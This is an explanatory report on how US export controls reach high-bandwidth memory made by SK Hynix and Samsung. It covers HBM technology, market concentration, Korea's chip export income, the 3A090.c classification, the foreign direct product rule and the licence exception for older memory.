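# Korean memory chips and the enforcement of AI chip export controls

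## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why do AI chip export controls cover it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies (single pieces of silicon circuitry) and place the stack right beside a processor, so that data moves between the two far faster than it could from ordinary memory. Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States together make 97% of it, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on the export rules.

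Since December 2024 the United States has restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, as part of a wider set of controls on AI chips. Korean companies make most HBM, so the restriction works only if they comply. Three companies make HBM in total, but how easy it is to control also depends on what the product is, how the rules cover it, and what happens to it after it leaves the factory.

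### Inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. The package holds several pieces of silicon from different factories. The logic die does the calculations and comes from a foundry, a company that makes logic dies to other companies' designs. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. The HBM stacks sit next to the logic die, five on an H100 and eight on Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. The die and the stacks rest on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring that carries signals between them. The interposer rests on a substrate that connects the package to a circuit board.

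Joining these parts is called packaging. TSMC's method is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). In *Export Controls and HBM* (December 2024), the analyst Ray Wang estimated that TSMC had about 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity. Wang also estimated that HBM makes up half the cost of an H100, while the logic die and packaging together make up 40%.

HBM is fast mostly because it sends data over many connections at once. An ordinary DDR5 module, the kind in a server or desktop computer, has 64 data connections running at 6.4 gigabits per second each, for a total of about 51 gigabytes per second (GB/s) at eight bits to the byte. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, can run each connection at the same speed but has 1,024 of them, which gives 819 GB/s. That many wires are practical only over a very short distance, so the stack has to sit beside the logic die.

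Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, two engineers at Google, list the generations and their maximum ratings:

| Generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity per stack (GB) | Nvidia chip that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 |
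| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | R100 |

### Why memory limits performance

A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the logic die busy. During decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and a stored record of the conversation so far. It does very little arithmetic on each byte it fetches, so the logic die is idle much of the time. The usual approximation for the time per decode step is (*W* + *K*) / *B*, where *W* is the size of the weights, *K* the size of the stored record and *B* the memory bandwidth.

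DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, has 670 GB of weights according to *BOOST* (2026), a paper on memory access in AI chips. If we leave out *K* and assume that two accelerators hold the model in sixteen HBM4 stacks, each running at 1,638 GB/s, the stacks together deliver about 26,200 GB/s. One reading of the weights then takes 670 / 26,200, or 0.026 seconds, which allows 39 readings a second. With sixteen DDR5 modules at 51 GB/s each instead, the total falls to 816 GB/s and one reading takes 0.82 seconds, so the same two logic dies can read the weights only about 1.2 times a second.

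DeepSeek R1 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for any one token, so a single user would wait less than either figure suggests, though the ratio between them would still be 32 to 1. Chips also fall short of their rated bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of small models serving one user at a time, in which a cheap Nvidia L4 reached 81% of its rated 300 GB/s and an H100 only 27% of its rated 3,350 GB/s. The H100's bandwidth advantage in that test was less than fourfold, compared with elevenfold by rating. That is still a large advantage, but rated bandwidth is a poor guide to how much a buyer loses by going without the best memory.

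Ma and Patterson liken training to prefill, where the limit is often calculation rather than memory. Bandwidth is therefore a better reason to call HBM critical for running AI models than for training them, though US officials call it critical for both. Memory has become more of a constraint, however. Models that reason at length before answering spend more of their time in decode, and processor speed has for years grown faster than memory bandwidth, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Between 2012 and 2022, the calculating speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold on one standard measure, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

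### A separate product from a separate factory

SK Hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, after developing it with the American chip designer AMD. Production starts as it does for any DRAM, with memory cells on a silicon wafer. The manufacturer then makes thousands of tiny vertical holes through each die and fills them with metal to form "through-silicon vias", which carry signals up and down the stack. It bonds the dies together, up to sixteen in the newest generations, on top of a base die that handles communication with the processor. The finished stack is a testable component, which goes to TSMC or another packaging firm to be packaged with a logic die.

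Memory and logic are made as separate pieces of silicon because they need different manufacturing processes. Ma and Patterson find that logic built in a DRAM process is slower and uses more power, and that it takes up room memory cells would otherwise fill. Two American start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid DRAM by filling their chips with SRAM, a faster kind of memory that takes up far more space per bit. Language models grew too large for SRAM alone, and both companies later had to add external DRAM. Stacked flash storage may one day replace some HBM, but flash wears out with repeated writing, so a system would still need DRAM for data that changes often.

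As AI Frontiers points out, this division of labour lets a government restrict memory separately from logic dies. HBM has its own makers, price and shipments. A Chinese company that can get logic dies, whether from a Chinese foundry or by other means, still cannot finish a competitive accelerator without HBM stacks to put beside them. But because HBM is a separate component, buyers can also stockpile it before a rule takes effect or resell it afterwards.

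### What the controls aim at

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first rules by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and run surveillance systems that violate human rights. It also cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, which makes it hard for a seller to tell civilian customers from military ones. That helps explain why the rules apply to China as a whole and not just to its army. By the time BIS added HBM to the controls, its aims had grown. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) said the controls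 were meant to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair its effort to build its own chip industry. The second aim is broader because it applies to a Chinese memory factory whoever its customers are.

Export controls did not cover high-bandwidth memory at first because the early rules mainly limited how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as an oversight. The early rules allowed Nvidia to adapt its H100 into the H20 for Chinese customers. Nvidia cut the number of processing cores to stay under the limits but kept HBM3, so the H20 remained well suited to running models. Huawei, meanwhile, was building its own accelerators with HBM2E from Samsung.

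The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), from the research arm of the US Congress, dates most of the steps up to September 2025. The main ones, with those that followed, are these:

- In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China.
- In October 2023 it redrew the limits to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first ones.
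- In December 2024 it restricted HBM, along with 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence.
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce.
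- In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 to China, which it had restricted that spring, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- In September 2025 it revoked, from the end of the year, the validated end-user status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, a standing permission to receive controlled equipment without a licence each time.
- Later that month it extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by half or more, but it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" in November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.
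- In December 2025, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government.
- In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that into effect, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing performance and on total memory bandwidth (6,500 GB/s).
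- In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to data centres anywhere that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and to AI chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's new control on data centres does not cover HBM as a separate item. That makes sense, because HBM cannot be rented remotely on its own. Since 2022, Washington has loosened its limits on some finished accelerators while keeping the restriction on the memory that Chinese firms need to build their own.

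### Memory as a chokepoint

Supporters of the memory restriction often call HBM a chokepoint. The term's current use comes largely from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). It argues that global networks of finance, information and production tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because businesses want scale and efficiency, and that governments can later use those hubs to coerce others. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and can "limit or penalize use of hubs by third parties" (the chokepoint effect). In a supply chain, a chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off.

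To exploit a small number of suppliers, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over them and institutions able to use it. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service banks use to send each other payment messages. The United States and its European allies could use it to gather information and to shut out Iran, as long as they agreed.

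HBM production is concentrated in three companies, but two of them are Korean, so Washington has to reach them through rules on foreign-made goods or through Seoul's cooperation. HBM also differs from SWIFT in an important way. A bank needs SWIFT for every payment, whereas a memory stack works for years after it is sold, wherever it ends up, so cutting off the supply does not affect stacks already sold. Hubs can also lose their power when countries that are shut out develop alternatives. Farrell and Newman recall that Germany put its efforts into wireless when British control of undersea telegraph cables shut it out, and China's memory makers are attempting something similar.

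### Three tests of enforceability

Enforceability is how far a rule can be made to hold in practice. Separating it into coverage, detection and deterrence is useful because having few suppliers may help with one but not another.

Coverage means whether a rule applies to the goods and transactions that matter. The export controls did not cover Nvidia's A800 and H800, so Nvidia sold them legally and inspections would not have stopped the sales. CSIS distinguishes such lawful workarounds from smuggling. The distinction is useful because preventing workarounds requires better rules, while preventing smuggling requires better enforcement.

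Detection means discovering diversion, which is export officials' term for a controlled good going to a forbidden buyer or use. Three producers with known factories are easier to watch than hundreds of traders. It is harder to see what happens after the sale, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed buyers in China.

A rule deters a company that expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. If *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the cost of the penalty and *G* the profit from the sale, the rule deters when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. At a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the penalty has to exceed ten times the profit. *p* also depends on how hard a violation is to prove, since a company's liability often depends on what it knew about the final use of its goods. Punishment can also take years. The American software firm Cadence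 pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that had begun in 2015. *F* varies by seller, and is large for a chipmaker with American customers and suppliers but almost nothing for a trading company set up for a single deal.

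## How much of the world's memory comes from Korea, and how much of Korea's income comes from memory?

SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the memory that AI chips need, and South Korea now earns more than half of its export income from semiconductors. These two facts mostly concern different products. The world depends on Korea most heavily for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Korean companies can no longer sell freely to China. Korea's chip income comes mainly from ordinary DRAM and from NAND flash, a storage memory that keeps its contents without power. American rules leave Korean companies free to sell both products to most Chinese buyers.

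### The world's dependence on Korean memory

SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in the Korean news story *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, so the two Korean companies together earned about 82%.

A year earlier the Korean total was similar, at 79%, but SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung only 15%. Samsung caught up by selling HBM4, which it began shipping in February 2026. Problems with the data signals in SK Hynix's own HBM4 delayed its customers' approval. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. The bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41%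 of all HBM in 2027, measured by storage capacity, and SK Hynix 39%, which would keep the Korean total at about four-fifths of the market.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000. Scaling the HBM shares so that they add up to 100 gives 49.5, 32.7 and 17.8, and the index is then

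49.5² + 32.7² + 17.8² = 3,836.

HBM's concentration index of 3,836 means the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 companies of equal size (10,000 divided by 3,836). American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. A year earlier the HBM index was about 4,760, assuming Micron made all the sales the Korean companies did not.

For export controls, the number of governments matters as well as the number of companies. If we count SK Hynix and Samsung as one supplier, because both answer to the South Korean government, the index is 82.2² + 17.8², or about 7,070, up from about 6,680 a year before. Competition between the companies increased, while Korea's share of the market rose slightly. A buyer unhappy with SK Hynix can turn to Samsung, but if both refuse to sell, only Micron is left, and it is under the same restriction.

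Korean companies have a smaller lead in other memory. Samsung and SK hynix together had 66.5% of DRAM revenue, including HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, had 9%, according to Counterpoint data in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Counterpoint's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) put the Korean share of NAND revenue at 47%. China's YMTC ranked third in NAND shipments, with 16%, but fifth in revenue, because it sells cheaper products and few expensive server drives.

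| Memory (revenue, 2026) | SK Hynix | Samsung | Largest other suppliers | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, second quarter | 50% | 33% | Micron 18% | 3,836 |
| All DRAM, third quarter | 28.7% | 37.8% | Micron 20.6%, CXMT 9% | about 2,800 |
| NAND, third quarter | 19% | 28% | Kioxia 15%, Micron 14% | about 1,850 |

In the NAND row, Micron's share and SanDisk's 11% in the index come from the TrendForce revenue figures in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점* (박, 2026).

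The shares in the table are by company, and both Korean companies make some of their memory in China. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. The share of the world's DRAM and NAND made in Korea is therefore lower than the table suggests. The two companies probably make most of their HBM in Korea, since Bernstein could estimate their HBM sales from the export records of a few Korean provinces.

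### Why memory and not logic

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated sales are today, but whether Korea is a chokepoint also depends on how quickly other suppliers could replace it. If both Korean companies stopped selling HBM, Micron would have to sell more than five times as much as it does now to fill the gap. It could not do so soon. Counterpoint expects most of the large new memory factories to start production only in 2028. Even in NAND, where there are more suppliers, most producers have already promised half of their 2027 capacity under long-term contracts.

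Korea has no such position in logic dies. Samsung has a foundry, but TSMC makes Nvidia's dies, so most accelerator production would continue without Samsung's.

CXMT and YMTC also make Korea's hold on Chinese buyers much weaker in ordinary memory than in HBM. A ban on selling ordinary DRAM to China would hurt Chinese computer and phone makers, but they could turn to a domestic supplier, which would gain their business.

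### What Korea earns from chips

South Korea exported $121.6 billion of goods in November 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Semiconductors accounted for $63.0 billion, or 51.8% of the total. 서 (2026), in *11월 수출 1216억달러 사상 최대⋯반도체 비중 첫 50% 돌파[종합]*, noted that the share had never before passed half. It was about 28% in November 2025, calculated from the trade ministry's growth rates.

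The 51.8% includes logic chips as well as memory. It leaves out solid-state drives, whose main component is NAND, because Korean statistics count them as computer equipment. Computer exports came to another $7.1 billion in November, having grown fivefold in a year, mainly because of demand for these drives.

Exports amount to about half of the Korean economy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chips make up about half of exports but less than a quarter of national income, because export figures count the full price of a chip, including imported materials and parts, whereas national income counts only the value Korea adds. Exports other than semiconductors also grew over the year, by 35%, although car exports fell slightly.

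### Price and volume

Most of the growth in chip exports comes from higher prices. Large buyers usually pay contract prices for memory, which they negotiate with the manufacturers. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, according to *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026), but most of the increase came before July. An 8-gigabit DRAM chip cost $27.50 in October, up 293% in a year, according to government figures in *반도체 수출 259% 폭증…10월 ICT 수출 703억 달러 '역대 최대'* (박, 2026). That implies a price of about $7 in October 2025. Over the same period, the price of a 128-gigabit NAND chip rose from about $4.35 to $30.60, then fell to $28.20 in November.

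The growth in the value of exports is the growth in price multiplied by the growth in volume. In October, Korea's chip exports were worth 3.59 times as much as a year earlier. There is no equally good figure for their volume, but the Bank of Korea's index for computers, electronics and optical devices, a group that includes memory, rose 51.2%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026). If chips grew in line with the group, then

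3.59 = 1.51 (volume) × 2.38 (price).

On a logarithmic scale, on which the two effects add up, price accounts for about two-thirds of the growth and volume for one-third.

A price factor of 2.38 is well below the nearly fourfold rise in the price of the 8-gigabit chip, probably in part because Korea sells much of its memory on terms that limit price increases. TrendForce estimates that long-term contracts cap the price of roughly half of all DRAM sold. HBM has also risen less than ordinary memory. According to Counterpoint, HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, while DDR revenue rose 500%, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell during the AI boom.

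The estimate may still overstate the role of volume. Choi found that NAND makers worldwide shipped only 14% more bits in the third quarter than a year earlier, while their revenue rose about 400%, so the price per bit must have more than quadrupled. Some of what the Bank of Korea counts as extra volume is probably a shift towards costlier products, such as HBM and server drives, rather than more memory. But Kang Gam-chan, a senior trade ministry official, said that new factories had also increased the amount of HBM Korea ships.

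Even with the more generous volume figure, higher prices explain nearly all of the rise in Korea's dependence. Chip exports in November 2025 were worth about $17.3 billion. At those prices, 51% more volume would have brought in $26.1 billion in November 2026, or 31% of exports instead of 51.8%. If memory prices returned to their level of a year ago, total exports would fall by about 30%, even if every customer, Chinese or American, kept buying the same volume.

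Kang expects strong chip exports until at least mid-2027 and does not think November's dip in NAND prices means the market has peaked. Counterpoint also expects prices to stay high through 2027. The shortage of new factories before 2028 supports the forecast, although a trade ministry has reasons to sound confident.

### How much of the trade with China is restricted

Korea exported $30.6 billion of goods to China in November and $26.2 billion to the United States. These totals cover all goods, including cosmetics for China and rechargeable batteries for the United States, so they don't measure chip sales. On these totals, China is Korea's largest customer, which may affect how willingly Seoul enforces American rules.

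A closer measure is Korea's exports of information and communications technology (ICT), which include chips, computers, phones and displays. Global Times' *South Korea's ICT exports to Chinese mainland, HK jump 213.1% in Oct* (2026) puts ICT exports to mainland China and Hong Kong at $27.2 billion in October. Chips made up 80% of Korea's ICT exports worldwide. If their share was the same in exports to mainland China and Hong Kong, Korea sold about $22 billion of chips there that month.

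Even without the restriction, HBM would make up only about a tenth of that trade if Chinese customers bought the same mix of memory as everyone else. Bernstein estimates that the two Korean companies had HBM revenue of $16.3 billion in the third quarter. TrendForce puts their revenue at $128 billion from all DRAM and about $46 billion from NAND, so HBM was 13% of their DRAM revenue and 9% of their memory revenue. The same mix in China would add about $2.3 billion of HBM a month to the $22 billion.

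Chinese AI companies might well want more HBM than the average customer, so a tenth could be too low. But SK Hynix and Samsung together sell only about $5.4 billion of HBM a month worldwide. Even if China bought all of it, that would equal only a quarter of what it already spends on Korean chips.

Korea's actual loss is probably smaller than either figure, because memory is scarce and the companies can sell elsewhere what they do not sell to China. They can also switch to making other kinds of memory, and at current prices for ordinary DRAM they lose little by doing so. When SK Hynix's HBM4 fell behind schedule in 2026, TrendForce found that the company moved some capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5, a low-power memory.

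### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the trade statistics

Trade statistics record where a shipment goes when it leaves Korea, which is often not where the memory ends up. Hong Kong sends many of the electronics it receives on to mainland China, but Korea lists the two separately. In the October figures, Korea's exports of all goods to the mainland were worth $27.0 billion, according to 정 (2026), in *1~10월 누적 수출, 사상 첫 9000억 달러↑…11월 연간 1조 달러 넘는다*. Its ICT exports alone were slightly higher, at $27.2 billion, when Hong Kong was included with the mainland.

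Hong Kong must account for the difference. If the mainland bought, say, $5 billion of other Korean goods that month, then $5.2 billion of the ICT exports went to Hong Kong. The figure for China alone leaves out that part of the trade.

Shipments through Taiwan also distort the trade data. When Korea ships HBM to TSMC for packaging, it records an export to Taiwan. The finished accelerator may then go to an American data centre or, when Washington allows it, to a Chinese one. Korean memory that reaches China inside a lawfully sold Nvidia chip therefore doesn't appear in Korea's figures for exports to China. Malaysia is another intermediate stop. It received 22% of Korea's HBM exports in September, and Bernstein thinks most of that probably came from SK Hynix. Korean customs data thus show fairly well how much HBM leaves the country but are a poor guide to who finally uses it.

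### Foreign tools in Korean factories

Korea's memory factories depend on foreign technology. Samsung and SK Hynix both need extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses short-wavelength light to print very fine patterns on silicon, to make their newest DRAM. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, supply equipment that lays down thin films and etches patterns and holes into them. KLA, also American, makes inspection tools that find defects. Tokyo Electron of Japan dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before lithography.

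The boom has increased these purchases. Korea's import volume rose 14.9% in the year to October, and *10월 수출물가 상승 전환⋯환율·유가 하락에 수입물가 ↓* (홍, 2026) lists chipmaking machinery among the causes. Korea has its own toolmakers, and their exports are growing, but none makes a substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

In 2019, during a dispute with Korea over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan used this kind of dependence by tightening export licensing for three chemicals that Korean chip and display factories needed. Production continued, and Korea spent the following years developing other sources. But lithography machines are harder to replace than chemicals, and a production line can stall for lack of one tool that only one supplier makes.

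Chipmaking tools also give their makers more lasting influence than memory does. Unlike an HBM stack, a lithography or etching machine needs spare parts, software and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, so a Korean factory depends on its foreign suppliers long after buying the equipment.

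## How does American law reach memory made in Korea?

The United States claims jurisdiction over Korean HBM because Korea's memory factories use American tools. BIS relied on that claim when it restricted HBM in December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) is mostly about chipmaking equipment, but a short part adds HBM to the American list of controlled goods, with a narrow exception for older memory.

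### What counts as restricted memory

BIS gives each controlled good a classification code. HBM has the code 3A090.c, next to the codes for AI chips themselves, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Memory falls under 3A090.c if its "memory bandwidth density" is above 2:

density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (mm²).

BIS limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth so that chip designers could not get around the control by using more, smaller stacks. The limit also applies to memory that departs from the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by slightly altering the design and selling it under another name. Ordinary memory is far below the limit. A DDR5 module running at 51 GB/s would have to be smaller than 26 mm² to reach it.

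The code covers HBM that a company ships separately, including a stack fixed to a small interface chip. Once a packaging firm has joined the stacks to a processor, the rules for the finished chip apply instead.

### Which generations the rule catches

Analysts disagree about where the ban begins. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, countrywide controls start at a density of 3.3, so HBM2 can still be sold under conditions. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes an effective ban on HBM2E and everything newer, and doesn't mention conditions on HBM2.

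Shipping high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China requires a US licence if the stack's memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, though a stack below 3.3 may qualify for an exception. BIS stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded 2, so even HBM2 needs either a licence or the exception.

Dividing each generation's maximum bandwidth by the two limits gives the area a stack would need to get under them:

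| Generation | Maximum bandwidth (GB/s) | Area needed to escape the control (mm²) | Area needed to qualify for the exception (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 154 | 93 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 231 | 140 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 410 | 248 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 627 | 380 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 621 |

SK Hynix's HBM2 stack measures 7.75 by 11.87 mm, or about 92 mm². At 256 GB/s, a common speed for that generation, an HBM2 stack has a density of 256 / 92 = 2.8 GB/s per mm², so it is controlled but can qualify for the exception. The fastest HBM2, at 307 GB/s, has a density of 3.34, which is slightly too high for the exception. HBM2E stacks are larger, at roughly 110 mm², but their density is still higher, at about 4.2.

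Rhodium Group's account of the practical effect is therefore roughly correct. CSIS presents the exception's limit as the control's limit, although officials confirmed to CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 through with strict checks. The treatment of the fastest HBM2 may be an unintended result of where BIS set the limit.

Newer memory exceeds both limits by much more. Micron rates its HBM4 at over 2,800 GB/s, above the maximum in the table, so a stack would have to cover at least 1,400 mm² to avoid control. If a stack comes inside a larger package, BIS counts the area of the package, so a seller could in principle lower the density by using a bigger package. But the buyer would then have to remove the stack to place it beside a logic die.

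### Where the memory may not go

Sellers need an American licence to ship 3A090.c memory to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, a list of 24 countries under US arms embargoes. The list includes China, and Morrison Foerster notes that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

The restriction also applies to Chinese companies abroad. Wherever the memory is going, the seller needs a licence if it knows that the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. In CSIS's example, Huawei cannot lawfully buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam. By default, BIS refuses applications to supply Chinese-owned companies and approves applications to supply foreign-owned companies operating in China.

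A shipment to an address in China needs a licence whoever the buyer is. A shipment to Malaysia or Taiwan needs one only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that it is for a company based in China or another embargoed country. This second rule covers the large share of Korean HBM that goes to Malaysia.

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but BIS gave HBM sellers until 31 December to comply. Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to buy as much HBM as they could in those four weeks.

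Samsung had more to lose from the controls than SK Hynix. Tsai's *US tightened chip controls put Samsung's China operations at risk* reported analysts' estimate that China accounted for 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue, some of it from older products such as HBM2, while SK Hynix sold mainly to American technology companies.

The December rule also restricted equipment for making HBM, including tools that etch the deep holes for through-silicon vias. BIS changed its definition of advanced DRAM as well. The old definition was based on the size of the features on a die, so a Chinese factory could raise memory density by stacking dies without meeting it. The new one is based on the whole stack's capacity per unit of area.

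### The exception for older memory

BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out how a company can ship memory with a density below 3.3 to China without a licence. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes South Korea. The company that designed the chip must buy the memory itself, and the seller must ship it directly to the packaging site, not through a distributor. The site cannot be in a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and the finished product must generally stay below the performance limits for restricted AI chips. A designer cannot use the exception if other rules bar it from receiving the memory.

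If the packaging firm is American or allied, it must confirm in writing that it sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other packaging firm, including a Chinese one, must send the chips back to the memory seller, which counts the stacks inside them before passing them on. If more than 1% of the stacks are missing, the seller must find out why before it does further business with the designer or the packaging firm. If it cannot, it must report the missing stacks to BIS within 60 days of discovering the gap.

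If Samsung sent 10,000 stacks to a Chinese packaging firm, the firm could fail to return 100 of them without triggering a report. BIS had to allow some tolerance because packaging always ruins some parts. A hundred HBM2 stacks would equip only about a dozen eight-stack accelerators. BIS expected about ten discrepancy reports a year from all sellers combined.

BIS also issued a temporary general licence, which companies can use without applying. BIS intended it to let non-Chinese companies keep using their sites in China to assemble and test products containing HBM for customers elsewhere. It also allowed HBM in products that BIS does not class as advanced computing, such as some consumer electronics. The 2024 rule set it to expire on 31 December 2026.

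### From an American tool to a Korean stack

A country's export controls normally apply to goods that leave its territory. American controls also apply to some foreign goods that contain American parts, usually when those parts make up more than 25% of the value. Neither rule would cover an HBM stack that SK Hynix makes in Icheon, South Korea, and sells directly to a Chinese customer.

The foreign direct product rule covers Korean-made HBM because it depends on how the factory made the stack, not on what the stack contains. BIS has several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers. It wrote the version that applies to HBM in October 2022, for advanced computing chips from foreign factories. In 2024 BIS only had to add HBM to the list of controlled goods. The two new versions it issued that December cover chipmaking equipment.

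Under the 2022 version, a foreign product comes under American jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The same applies if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is such a direct product. The regulations define a major component as equipment essential to production, including test equipment. An etching machine from Lam Research in California, used on the wafers that become HBM in Icheon, is enough to bring that HBM under American jurisdiction.

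When a stack falls under American jurisdiction, SK Hynix has to check its classification, destination and recipient to see whether it needs a licence. The company needs none to ship a stack to TSMC in Taiwan for use in an Nvidia chip for an American customer. Shipping the same stack to Huawei would require a licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse.

### Why the rule is hard to escape

One qualifying tool is enough to bring a factory under the rule, so cutting American equipment to a small share does not exempt it. Replacing the American machines with Japanese ones might not exempt it either, because the rule also covers tools that foreign companies make outside the United States if those tools are direct products of specified American technology or software. Samsung and SK Hynix would have to trace the origins of every essential machine in the plant and of the software they use to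 design the dies.

BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one. BIS made that finding for one of its new equipment rules, but the finding applies just as well to DRAM. CSIS likewise says the United States has jurisdiction because Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with American equipment.

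The United States had already used this method successfully on a large foreign manufacturer. In 2020 it stopped TSMC from making chips Huawei had designed, on the ground that TSMC relied heavily on American equipment.

But a legal claim this broad also covers companies that ignore it. CSIS notes that under the new equipment rules, even a machine that a Chinese company built entirely from Chinese-made chips would fall under American jurisdiction, because in 2024 those chips would have come from factories with American tools. American officials did not expect Chinese companies in China to comply, but they did expect the rules to change the behaviour of American and allied companies, which have business to lose. Samsung and SK Hynix clearly belong to that group, but a new memory maker with no American customers and no need for more American tools would not, even if it had used the same machines.

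### Which allies Washington exempted

BIS offered friendly governments a way to make their own decisions about exports of the controlled equipment. It named 33 countries whose companies could export the equipment without an American licence, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. The list did not include South Korea, or Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, which also have equipment companies.

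BIS said it granted the exemption because the 33 governments belonged to multilateral export control agreements and had the authority to control the equipment themselves. Rhodium Group points out that many of the 33 make little chipmaking equipment, so the exemption is mostly symbolic for them. South Korea belongs to the same agreements but, according to CSIS, was not exempted because it had not adopted controls equivalent to the American ones. Korean toolmakers such as SEMES therefore came under American licensing even for sales from Korea. They could become exempt if Seoul put the same tools on its own control list and judged license applications by the same policy as the United States.

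The BIS rule's exclusions for countries with equivalent controls cover equipment but not HBM. If Seoul adopted an identical ban on HBM, a Korean company would still need an American licence to sell it to China. Korea would take on the work and diplomatic consequences of its own ban without getting back any authority over those sales.

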